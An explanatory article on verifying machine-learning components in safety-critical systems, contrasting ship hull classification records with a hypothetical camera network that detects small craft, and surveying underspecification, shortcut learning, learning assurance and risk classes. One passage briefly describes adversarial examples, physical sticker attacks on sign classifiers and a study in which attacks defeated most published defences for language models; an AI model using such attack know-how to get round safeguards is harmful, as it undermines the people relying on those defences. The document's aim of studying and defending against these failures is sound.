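# Verifying machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

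## How is a ship's structure certified, and what is a learned component?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Ships, aircraft and road vehicles are examples, and someone other than the builder usually has to check them before they enter service. Machine learning complicates that check because it adds a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out themselves. The check on a ship's steel structure took its present form over more than two centuries. It relies largely on records of which steel went into the hull, how thick each part is, how the yard welded it, and how much has since rusted away.

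### Classification

A classification society sets technical rules for ships, checks designs and construction against them, and surveys ships in service. The practice began in 1760, when underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships they were insuring. Their register graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. The grades have mostly gone, and a ship today is either in class or out of it. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade, according to an estimate in IACS's *Classification societies* (2022).

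The rules set minimum scantlings, the dimensions of a ship's structural members, such as plate thickness and frame size. All IACS members apply the same text, the Common Structural Rules, to larger bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers. In the January 2024 edition from the Polish Register of Shipping, PRS (2024), the designer starts with the loads from sea pressure, cargo, liquid sloshing in tanks and the bending of the whole hull in waves. The designer then calculates the minimum thickness and stiffener size needed to carry those loads, and checks the structure for yielding, buckling and fatigue. The rules also assume that the owner states what the ship is for, the builder documents its operating limits, and the crew knows and keeps to them. Some of these limits appear in the ship's class notation, such as the maximum cargo density for many large bulk carriers designed for cargo lighter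 than three tonnes per cubic metre.

These standards keep changing. IACS issued 78 new or revised requirements, interpretations and recommendations in 2025, according to IIMS's *IACS 2025 Annual Review published*.

Once the design is done, the classification society reviews the plans. According to *Plan approval*, from the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass), the review ranges from the structural strength of all essential parts to the reliability of propulsion and steering.

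The steel must come from a works that the society has approved for that type and grade. IACS's *Normal and higher strength hull structural steels* (2017) requires ordinary hull steel to have a yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently, of at least 235 megapascals (MPa). The steel must also be tough, meaning that it resists sudden cracking. Steel loses toughness in the cold, so the grades differ mainly in the temperature at which toughness is tested. In the Charpy test, a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the machine measures the energy the bar absorbs. For plate up to 50 mm thick, Grade E steel must absorb an average of at least 27 joules at −40 °C in bars cut along the rolling direction, Grade D must absorb the same at −20 °C, and Grade A has no impact requirement.

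The society's surveyor normally selects and stamps the test pieces and watches the tests. One tensile test can represent a batch of up to 50 tonnes if the pieces are similar, come from the same cast and are in the same condition of supply. This is reasonable because steel from one cast, rolled in the same way, has nearly the same properties throughout. The material certificate lists the cast, grade, steelworks, chemical analysis and test results. The steelmaker must be able to trace every finished piece back to its cast. If a plate bearing the society's brand later fails the tests, the manufacturer must deface the brand.

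Surveyors also visit the shipyard to compare the structure with the approved plans. The rules cover the design of weld joints and their non-destructive examination, which uses methods such as ultrasound to look for hidden flaws without damaging the weld. If everything is satisfactory after sea trials, the society issues a certificate.

From then on, corrosion is the main reason the records stop matching the ship. Surveys follow a five-year cycle, with an annual survey, a more thorough one about halfway, and a special survey at the end to renew the certificate. For tankers, IACS's *Hull Surveys of Double Hull Oil Tankers* (2018) prescribes thickness measurements and close-up surveys, in which the surveyor is normally within arm's reach of the steel. Each member has a renewal thickness, below which the owner must replace it. A member that has lost more than 75 percent of the thickness it is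 allowed to lose has "substantial corrosion" and needs further measurements. If a plate may lose 4 mm, for example, these start once it has lost more than 3 mm. Close-up surveys are beginning to rely less on the surveyor being physically near the steel. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, amended its inspection code for bulk carriers and tankers to address remote inspection techniques, as DNV's *IMO MSC 111* describes.

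Classification societies acknowledge that this process has gaps. Surveyors inspect only a sample of the structure, guided by the ship's age and by experience of where structures corrode and crack. Between surveys, the society relies on the owner to report damage. IACS also stresses that a class certificate shows compliance with the rules and is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. The ship's safety depends on how good the rules are and on how people load, operate and maintain it.

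### From the records to a stress

The records are useful because an engineer can put them into a formula and get out a prediction. Take a single steel beam in the ship's structure. When a load bends it, the greatest stress in the steel is

σ = M / Z

where M is the bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, and Z is the section modulus, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Z depends on geometry alone. Anyone with the drawings, or with a set of thickness measurements, can calculate it.

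Suppose the moment is 300 kilonewton-metres (kN·m) and the section modulus is 2,000 cubic centimetres, which is 0.002 cubic metres. Then

σ = 300,000 N·m / 0.002 m³ = 150,000,000 N/m² = 150 MPa.

The mill certificate lists a yield strength of at least 235 MPa, so the stress in the beam is about 64 percent of the level at which it would start to deform permanently.

If corrosion removes a tenth of the modulus, Z falls to 1,800 cm³ and the stress rises to 167 MPa, or 71 percent of yield. The formula gives this result without a load test on the corroded beam. It also shows that, under the same moment, the beam would reach yield when Z had dropped to about 1,277 cm³, 36 percent below its original value. The formula can be used for untested loads too. The corroded beam would reach yield at a moment of 423 kN·m, compared with 470 kN·m for the new beam.

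A whole ship bends in a similar way when waves support her middle and leave the ends hanging, or the reverse. Naval architects therefore treat the hull as one large beam, the hull girder. IMO's resolution MSC.108(73) (2000) urges governments to ensure that oil tankers 130 metres or longer, built from July 2002, keep a hull girder section modulus of at least 90 percent of the requirement for a new ship. This is the same one-tenth loss as in the example, but applied to the hull's entire cross-section rather than one beam within it.

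The beam calculation does not cover every kind of failure. A plate can buckle before it yields. A weld can crack from fatigue after millions of small load cycles, even if the stress never comes near the yield strength. IACS warns that a welded joint in higher-strength steel may have no better fatigue strength than one in ordinary steel. The Common Structural Rules have separate checks for buckling and fatigue, which also calculate a margin from dimensions, material and loads.

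The load is probably the least certain number in the calculation. It rests on an assumption about the worst seas the ship will meet, and people in the industry dispute that assumption. IACS (2025) acknowledges concerns about the design waves behind a revision of the Common Structural Rules, which it expects to enter into force in July 2029. Even so, an engineer can work out the effect of an error in the load. A small change in the load causes a small change in the stress, in a known direction. If the true moment is 10 percent higher than the assumed one, the stress is also 10 percent higher.

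### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour was fitted to data by machine learning rather than written by engineers. For example, an autonomous cargo ship might have cameras mounted around its superstructure. A neural network draws a box around each small craft it detects in each image, such as a kayak, dinghy or open fishing boat, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The navigation system treats every box above a chosen score as a real boat and alters course or speed to avoid it.

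The cameras matter because other equipment often detects such boats poorly. A small wooden or fibreglass hull can give a weak radar echo. The boat may well have no identification transponder, because the international rule requiring one starts at 300 gross tonnage for cargo ships on international voyages (amended text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, 2026).

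To build the network, a team first collects images from ships at sea, and people draw a box by hand around every small craft in them. These labelled images are the training data. The network itself is a very long formula, f(x; w). Here x is the image, which for a colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels means about 6.2 million numbers, and w stands for the weights, perhaps 20 million adjustable numbers that determine what the formula does with the image. At the start the weights are random and the boxes are nonsense. A training program runs some images through the network and scores the errors with a loss function, which is large when boxes are missing, misplaced or superfluous. It then works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next images. After many thousands of rounds it has found weights that make the average loss over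 the n training images small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the set of hand-drawn boxes for image xᵢ and ℓ is the loss on that image. The team then freezes the weights and installs the network on the ship. At no point has anyone written down what a kayak looks like.

A small training loss is weak evidence that the network works well, because a network with enough weights can nearly memorise its training images and still do badly on new ones. The ship needs good generalisation, which is how well a learned component performs on inputs that were not in its training data. In the notation above, it is the expected value of the same loss over all the images the cameras will take in service, which nobody has yet.

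The team therefore estimates the network's detection rate on a held-out test set, a part of the labelled images set aside before training. If this set contains 2,000 small craft and the finished network finds 1,940 of them, the estimated rate is 97 percent. The estimate means little if anyone used the test images to train the network or to choose between versions of it. The test images should also come from different voyages than the training data, because successive video frames are almost identical, and testing on a near-copy of a training image shows little about how the network performs on new ones.

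Even a clean test measures performance only on the kind of images in the test set. Suppose all the data came from Norwegian fjords in summer, and the owner then moves the ship to a crowded tropical strait, with rain on the lenses, a low sun on the water and fishing boats of types absent from the data. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the inputs it receives in use. The detection rate may still be 97 percent or may be far lower, and there is no formula like σ = M / Z for calculating it from the training records. Inspecting the network would not reveal anything comparable to wastage in steel, because the weights have not changed since the test.

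### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

In 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, which sets out an approval process and defines the terms used for checking such a system. The code is non-mandatory, applies to cargo ships, and invites governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026.

The code defines verification as testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems, including hardware and software, meet the technical requirements at a given stage of their development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, and that they satisfy the requirements under normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. Suppose the camera network must find 95 percent of small craft within half a nautical mile. If it finds 97 percent on a suitable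 test set, it passes verification. But if the ship needs a full mile to turn away from a boat, the requirement was wrong, and the ship will fail validation even though the network met its specification.

(Machine-learning engineers use the second word differently. Their "validation set" is a batch of data for comparing versions of a model during development, and a good score on it validates nothing in the IMO's sense.)

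Both kinds of test need a statement of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. This is the operational design domain (ODD), which the code defines as the design range in which a system can operate as intended. It covers outside conditions, such as geography and weather, and internal events, such as the failure or degradation of a component. The design documents should give limits, such as the maximum wind speed and wave height, and the malfunctions that the designers can reasonably foresee. For the camera network, the ODD might be daylight, visibility of at least two nautical miles, waves below 2.5 metres, and no more than one camera out of action. The code also expects an autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. This is demanding for the camera network, because something on board has to measure the visibility.

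An ODD applies to one system or function, while the operational envelope describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. A ship can therefore be within its envelope while one of its systems is outside its ODD. In fog, for example, the camera network is outside its ODD. If the ship can carry on safely at lower speed with radar and a remote operator, it is still within its envelope, and the code treats the loss of the cameras as a degraded state. If it cannot, it has to enter a fallback state, a safer condition that its designers defined in advance, such as holding position until the fog lifts.

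## Why do construction records not show how a learned component will behave?

An engineer cannot work out from the camera network's weights whether it will find a kayak in heavy rain, even though the file of weights carried aboard is a more complete record than any steel certificate. One tensile test may represent 50 tonnes of plate, whereas the file lists all 20 million weights exactly, and the weights do not deteriorate with age as steel does.

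Fuhrmann (2026), in *Who Rules the Future?*, writes from the industry's side that classification rules grew up around steel and machinery that surveyors could test against known criteria, while decisions made by AI are "probabilistic rather than predictable". That is slightly inaccurate for a network with frozen weights, which returns the same boxes for the same image every time, apart from rounding differences between processors. Randomness enters earlier, in training, which starts from random weights. The practical difficulty is that nobody can predict the boxes without running the network on the image.

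Records can stand in for tests if four conditions hold:

- The recorded properties are the ones that govern failure.
- A tested theory links those properties to behaviour.
- Small deviations, in the part or in its load, have small effects.
- A margin covers whatever the theory leaves out.

For bending, a steel beam meets all four conditions, as the M / Z calculation showed, but the camera network does not fully meet any of them.

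### What the weights leave out

The weights and the image together determine the network's output, but no known quantity in the weight file relates to failure as simply as a plate's thickness relates to its strength. Nobody can tell, without trying it, whether raising the seven-millionth weight by 1 percent would make the network better or worse at finding dinghies. Comparing two files does not help much either. In a layer of 256 neurons (units that each add up weighted inputs), a programmer can reorder the neurons along with their connections in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways, each of which changes the file without changing the network's behaviour.

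An engineer can use the file to calculate the output for any given image, but each calculation tests only that image, whereas the beam formula covers every load. A frame of 6.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, allows roughly 10 to the power of 15 million different images. Nearly all of those are meaningless noise, but the ones a camera could take at sea are still far too many to run. Statistical learning theory offers general results about unseen images, but the standard ones assume that the new images come from the same source as the old, and an owner who moves the ship from a fjord to the tropics cannot guarantee that.

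Without a theory, it is hard to notice when a network scores well for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, a network learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. Skin-lesion classifiers, for example, have relied on the ink marks doctors draw beside suspicious spots.

Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. It reached an area under the curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They also found that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about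 one in a hundred from the other, so recognising the hospital system was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

The camera network could fail in the same way if most of its training images of kayaks had a shoreline in the background. Every entry in the development records could be correct, and a test set from the same voyages would not reveal the problem, which would appear when someone paddled a kayak across open water.

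### Equal test scores, different networks

Plates from the same cast, rolled in the same way, behave nearly alike, but networks from the same training procedure can differ in ways that an ordinary test doesn't show. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. The copies scored 75.9 percent on the ordinary test, give or take 0.11 of a percentage point. Thirty copies of a stronger model, BiT, scored 86.2 percent, give or take 0.09. The copies of each model would look interchangeable in an acceptance test of this kind, but their scores spread much more widely on stress tests with degraded images, such as pixelated ones.

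The paper's term for this is underspecification. The same data and training procedure can produce many different networks that do equally well on the ordinary test, and the data and procedure do not determine which one results.

An epidemic model shows how it happens with only two adjustable numbers. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

r = β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second with 30 percent. Better counts from the first few weeks would hardly help to choose between them. The camera network has 20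 million adjustable numbers.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical genetics. They built 1,000 models to predict a health measure from a person's genes, each using different but closely related genetic markers. They scored every model on people from the training population and on people from another population. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so picking the model that scored best on the training population was little better than picking one at random for the other population. They also showed, in a mathematical analysis of a simple network, that a small, well-chosen shift in the inputs could triple one model's expected error while hardly affecting another model with an equally good test score.

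These experiments are old, and current models score far higher. There is also contrary evidence. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models across a range of distribution shifts. Models that did better on the ordinary test usually did better on the shifted one too, and the relationship between the two scores was often nearly linear. If that held everywhere, a good test score would be something like a material certificate.

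Later work suggests that the straight line holds partly because of averaging. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images that broke the pattern, and found groups, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models with higher ordinary scores did worse. A new version of the camera network could therefore improve on tropical images overall but get worse at one type of fishing boat. Even where the straight line holds, someone has to collect and label images from the new waters to find out where it lies.

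### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow and colleagues' *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then changed the colour values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

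Their explanation is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n numbers in an image, and each weight has size m. Change every number by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score. The effects all add up, and the score falls by

ε × m × n.

If the same tiny changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the typical effect is only

ε × m × √n.

The deliberate change has √n times the effect of the random one, or about 2,500 times for a camera image with 6.2 million numbers. This calculation assumes a simple weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like one under small changes to the input for it to apply.

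The trick also works on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier misclassified it as the sign the researchers had chosen in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

How much this matters to a ship is open to argument. By the same arithmetic, accidental changes such as spray on a lens have much less effect than deliberate ones, because they do not form the worst possible pattern. Unless somebody wants to hide a boat, the camera network may never receive an adversarial example. The result still means that engineers can't assume, as they do with steel, that a small difference will have a small effect, so a test on one image does not cover the images that look just like it. Some methods can prove a limit on the effect for a particular image, but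 they require extra computation.

Defences have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences for language models, which face the same kind of problem with text. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

### A margin of unknown size

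The margin on a beam works because engineers can calculate how much of it an unexpected condition will use up. The camera network's 97 percent detection rate is two points above a requirement of 95 percent, but nobody can calculate which conditions those two points would cover. A wet lens might lower the rate by half a point or by forty.

The score on each box is not a margin either, as the 99.3 percent gibbon shows. If the ship's operators lowered the threshold for accepting a box, the navigation system would catch some boats it now misses, but the ship would also swerve for more waves. At any usable threshold, the system would still miss a boat that gets no box or a box with a score near zero.

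An annual survey is enough for steel, but Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describe continuous monitoring as necessary for machine learning "to handle unpredictable behaviours".

### Why software records do not fill the gap

Ordinary software has no yield strength, and nobody can test every input to an autopilot. Authorities still certify such software, so its records may be a better model for the camera network than those used for steel. The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C. Its users trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and trace the code back to the requirements, to check that no code is missing or unnecessary. They also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code.

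For the most critical software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if a contact is close and approaching, or if the operator presses a button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Close | Approaching | Button | Alarm |
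|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the contact is close, and the alarm changes. The first and third tests isolate the effect of "approaching" in the same way, and the last two isolate the effect of the button. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second test would expose the mistake. The method works because the program's behaviour is determined by decisions that people wrote down one at a time.

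The code that runs a neural network has few decisions. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for the next layer. One photograph of an empty sea can therefore exercise almost every line. An untrained network with random weights runs the same code and gets the same coverage, but draws its boxes in nonsensical places. Tracing has a similar problem, because the requirement to detect small craft leads to the entire file of weights, and no group of weights can be traced to kayaks in particular.

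In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers and concluded that most existing standards did not fit machine learning. They trace the mismatch to how the software is built. Programmers write an ordinary program's rules as code, but training derives a network's rules from data, so a specification also has to cover the data and the learning process. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, from an industry group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales, similarly wrote in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that data essentially determine a learned component's behaviour, as instructions do for a classical algorithm.

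Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting active neurons instead of executed lines of code. A test set has full neuron coverage if every neuron becomes active on at least one image. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage produced test sets that exposed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. Covering every combination of neurons is infeasible, since a million neurons that can each be on or off have 2 to the power of a million combinations.

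Safety engineers also keep a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences for the system. But a network can miss a kayak while the camera, the processor and the code all work as designed. Howard, Chilcott and Parkin, in *Unmanned and autonomous maritime*, describe this as the new problem in automated driving, where a system must also be safe "in the absence of a failure". They look to the car industry's standards for a way to deal with it at sea. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, notes that there is still little research on adapting classical analyses to functions driven by AI.

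### Hull rules extrapolate too

A naval architect could object that this account is too generous to steel, since no one has tested a new hull in the worst storm of its life. The rules apply results from laboratory beams and older ships to a ship that has not been built, which is also a kind of generalisation. American rules go further. *Alternate design considerations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the Coast Guard approve a vessel structure of novel design or special materials if systematic analysis based on engineering principles shows that it is strong enough.

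The regulation also lists what the owner must submit, including material specifications, the expected operating environment, the resulting loads and the design limitations. Engineers use these as inputs to a theory and extrapolate along a few known quantities, such as length, thickness and wave height. They know roughly where the theory stops working for each quantity. For the camera network, nobody has a short list of quantities that describes how far a new image is from the old ones.

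But engineers have been wrong about steel. During the Second World War, American shipyards built thousands of merchant ships with welded hulls, including 2,710 Liberty cargo ships. An official board reported in 1946 that 970 of about 4,700 welded merchant ships had suffered fractures. A few ships broke in two. The tanker *Schenectady* split almost in half in January 1943 while docked in calm water, even though the calculated stress in its deck was about 68 MPa, far below the steel's yield strength.

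The steel had passed its tests. Certificates at the time recorded strength and how far a sample stretched before breaking, but not notch toughness, the property that the Charpy test measures. Much of this steel had very little notch toughness in cold weather. Riveted hulls had withstood cracks better because a crack often stopped at the edge of a plate, whereas in a welded hull it could keep going. Metallurgists at the US National Bureau of Standards later tested plates from broken ships at the temperatures of the accidents. The plates where cracks had started generally absorbed less energy in the Charpy test than those where cracks had stopped.

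The theory arrived later. For a wide plate with a crack of length 2a through it, the stress at fracture is

σ = K / √(πa)

where K is the toughness of the steel. Take a brittle steel with K = 50 MPa·√m. At 150 MPa, the stress in the earlier beam example, it breaks once the crack is about 7 cm long. If the steel is three times as tough, the crack has to reach about 64 cm. The old calculation was correct about yielding, but it had no term for a crack.

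So the objection has some force. The wartime yards had reason to believe that they met all four conditions, but they were missing a property that governed failure. Researchers may likewise not yet have discovered what to measure in learned components. Without waiting for the theory, the yards rounded off the square hatch corners where many cracks began and added riveted strips to stop cracks from spreading, and fractures became less common.

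### Looking for the equivalent of toughness

Researchers have looked for a number that would do for networks what the Charpy test does for steel. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 candidates on more than 10,000 trained networks. Many were based on the size of the weights, or on how much the loss rises when the weights are changed slightly. Some of the second kind predicted generalisation fairly well, but several measures based on size tended to rate networks that generalised worse as better. The test was also an easy one, because the new images were of the same kind as the training images, and a ship needs a measure that still works when the images change.

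The search will probably be harder than it was for steel. A small bar can represent a whole batch of plate because toughness is a property of the material, but a network has no small sample that behaves like the rest of it. A network's failures may also have many unrelated causes, such as a shoreline or an unusual paint colour, and a single number would have to summarise them all.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, could supply a different kind of record. It already helps find particular faults. If an analysis shows that kayak detections depend on the shoreline, the team can reject the network before anyone takes it to sea. Approving a network is harder, because the team would need to know that no other shortcut remains.

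For the camera network, a good result might be a small group of neurons that respond to a hull against water, with evidence that every detection of a small craft depends on them. A surveyor could then test that group in rain, glare and poor light, much as a metallurgist tests a notched bar at −40 °C. The measurement would be worth recording only if it predicted misses on images not used in the analysis, and still did so after retraining. Researchers can often identify what individual neurons respond to. They do not yet have a complete account of how a large network reaches its outputs, so they cannot rule out another path to a detection through the 20 million weights.

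## Can records of data and training replace material certificates?

A classification society could still certify the camera network from records. These would cover where the images came from, who labelled them, and how the team trained and tested the network, rather than casts and plate thicknesses. Aviation engineers call this evidence learning assurance. It lets other people trust the trained model by showing that the team planned, controlled and recorded its data collection, training and testing.

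The best-known version of this approach came out of two projects between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight-control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft as its example. Daedalean was developing such systems for sale, so it had an interest in a process that it could pass. The report also doesn't bind EASA in any future certification. But *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, written by an industry group, reports compatible findings.

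### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a development project as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the parts, and the right side runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean drew two Vs side by side, forming a W. The first V ends with a trained network that has passed its tests on the developers' computers, and the second ends with that network running on the equipment that will be installed in the aircraft.

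The team begins by writing requirements for the data, based on the ODD. The ODD gives developers a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). For the camera network, the list might include kayaks, dinghies and open fishing boats, in rain and low sun, at distances of up to one nautical mile. Writing the list can expose a problem before anyone takes a picture. If a camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels, a four-metre kayak a nautical mile away is only about four pixels wide, so the ship may need narrower lenses and more cameras. An auditor can compare the finished list with the ODD.

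The team then collects and labels the images and divides them into separate sets for training, for comparing versions and for the final test. A record of each image's voyage, date, camera and weather lets a checker confirm that no voyage appears in both the training set and the test set. The labellers need written instructions because they might otherwise disagree about whether a paddleboard counts as a small craft or whether to draw a box around a half-hidden dinghy.

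*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) lists independent annotators and independent review of a random sample of labels among the ways to control the quality of marine data. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 labels and finds 10 wrong. That suggests an error rate of about 2 percent, which is uncomfortably close to the 3 percent of boats the network missed in its test. Reviewers will also miss any boat too faint to see in the image, and if nobody drew a box around it, the test does not count it as a miss. The team would need another source to find such boats, such as GPS tracks from boats it sent out itself.

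The team may also use an AI program to draw the first version of the boxes. EASA (2026) suggests to other aviation authorities that such a tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. If the team relies on the boxes without checking them, the tool needs an assessment in proportion to the risk.

Before training, the team decides how it will measure success, which network designs it will try and how it will choose between them. Recording these decisions in a dated plan makes it harder to pick a measure afterwards that makes the results look good. During training, the team should keep a log of the data version, the settings, the random seed and every version of the network tried, along with the final weights.

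Next, the team runs the chosen network on the test set. The result is a detection rate and a list of missed boats, which goes to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Cima and colleagues allow a team to test several versions on the same test set, but warn that it must control this carefully. Suppose 20 versions would each find 95 percent of boats in the long run. On a test set of 2,000 boats, chance typically moves a score by

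√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. The best of the 20 would then score about 96 percent without being any better than the rest. (The effect is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same boats.) An auditor needs the log to know whether a reported 96 percent was the only attempt or the best of 20.

The second V begins when engineers move the network to the ship's processor, which usually differs from the computers used for training. To save memory and time, they may store each weight as one of 256 values instead of as a 32-bit number, which shrinks the file of 20 million weights from 80 megabytes to 20. This changes nearly every weight slightly. If the threshold is 0.5, a dinghy's score could drop from 0.51 to 0.49, and the navigation system would ignore it.

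The team therefore has to check accuracy again on the ship's hardware, and measure how long the network takes per image and how much memory it uses. These results matter more than the earlier ones because they describe the network the ship will use.

Finally, an independent checker confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly throughout. The checker might find that 300 test images came from a voyage that was also in the training set. Conventional system tests against the original requirements complete the W.

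### When are the data good enough?

The checker can judge the data by the two properties EASA looks for, completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they do in service.

It is hard for a test set to both represent the ship's route and include enough rare craft. If one small craft in a hundred on the route is a kayak, a representative test set of 2,000 boats contains 20 kayaks. The network in the earlier example missed 60 boats, which could include every kayak. Adding several hundred kayaks would show whether the network misses them, but the overall detection rate would no longer apply to the route. The team can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each type of craft.

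To show that the data are complete, a team can divide the ODD into small boxes, called hypercubes, and look for empty ones, as EASA's guidance suggests. The number of boxes grows quickly. Suppose the team uses three bands of visibility, four of wave height, four of sun height, four of sun direction, three of rain, six types of craft, four distances and three kinds of background. That makes

3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 41,472 boxes.

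A test set of 2,000 boats cannot cover even 5 percent of the possible combinations of conditions. The team could instead aim only to cover every pair of conditions, such as a kayak in heavy rain or a low sun with a shoreline behind the boat. There are only 417 such pairs, so each would appear about 134 times on average. But the network could still fail when three conditions coincide, such as a kayak in heavy rain against a shoreline, and the data might not include that case.

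EASA ran a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find practical ways to make these judgements. EASA's report on the project proposes a grid from which developers can choose methods for assessing the data's completeness and representativeness. It recommends checks at two points in the W, first when the team prepares the data and again when the independent checker reviews the data and the trained network.

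A method based on the grid can reveal gaps only in the conditions that someone thought to list. If the team had left the background off the list, a data set in which every kayak was near a shoreline could pass, and the network could learn the shortcut described earlier. Once they added it, they would find the gap by counting.

### How much checking does each use need?

A camera network that steers a ship needs stronger evidence than a program that orders spare parts. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a scheme for sorting such uses in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. At the time, some functional safety standards explicitly prohibited AI.

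The scheme sorts the technology into three classes according to how well engineers can check it:

- **Class I:** Existing safety standards are enough. A learned component can qualify if it is simple enough for engineers to understand and verify what it learned.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** No known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

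One system can contain components of more than one class. The code that multiplies the weights may be Class I, while the network it runs is more likely to be Class II or III.

A separate scale covers what the AI does. The ship examples here are hypothetical.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, and can make automatic decisions | Camera detections change the ship's course |
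| A2 | In a safety-related system, but cannot make automatic decisions | A diagnostic program reports a failing camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A program helps design the collision-avoidance software |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A program suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends the ship through busier waters |
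| D | Isolated from the safety function | A program on a separate computer orders spare parts |

Barker and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical vessel much like the one in this example. Its collision-avoidance system uses cameras and a neural network to identify objects. They place the network in Class II and Level A1 when the vessel is fully autonomous. They assume that the network does not keep learning at sea and that other equipment, such as radar, backs up the cameras.

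The team can easily stop the network from learning at sea by freezing its weights. TR 5469 would require this anyway, since its example table allows learning in service only at Level D. The radar backup is harder to guarantee because radar may miss the boats that the cameras are meant to find, which weakens the argument for Class II. The designers could respond by limiting where the ship operates or by adding a fallback state, both among the measures Barker and colleagues suggest.

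Putting the network in Class II does not determine how much evidence is enough. Barker and colleagues examine one property in detail, whether the team can specify the task properly. Their criteria include the amount of data, object types, weather, geography, background and labelling quality, but set no amounts, so a team could address every item with either 5,000 images or 5 million.

They recommend starting with little autonomy in narrow conditions, then relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. At first, a person might authorise each manoeuvre, an arrangement they treat as Level A2. The evidence would become part of a wider argument that the whole ship is safe enough.

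### Rules in progress

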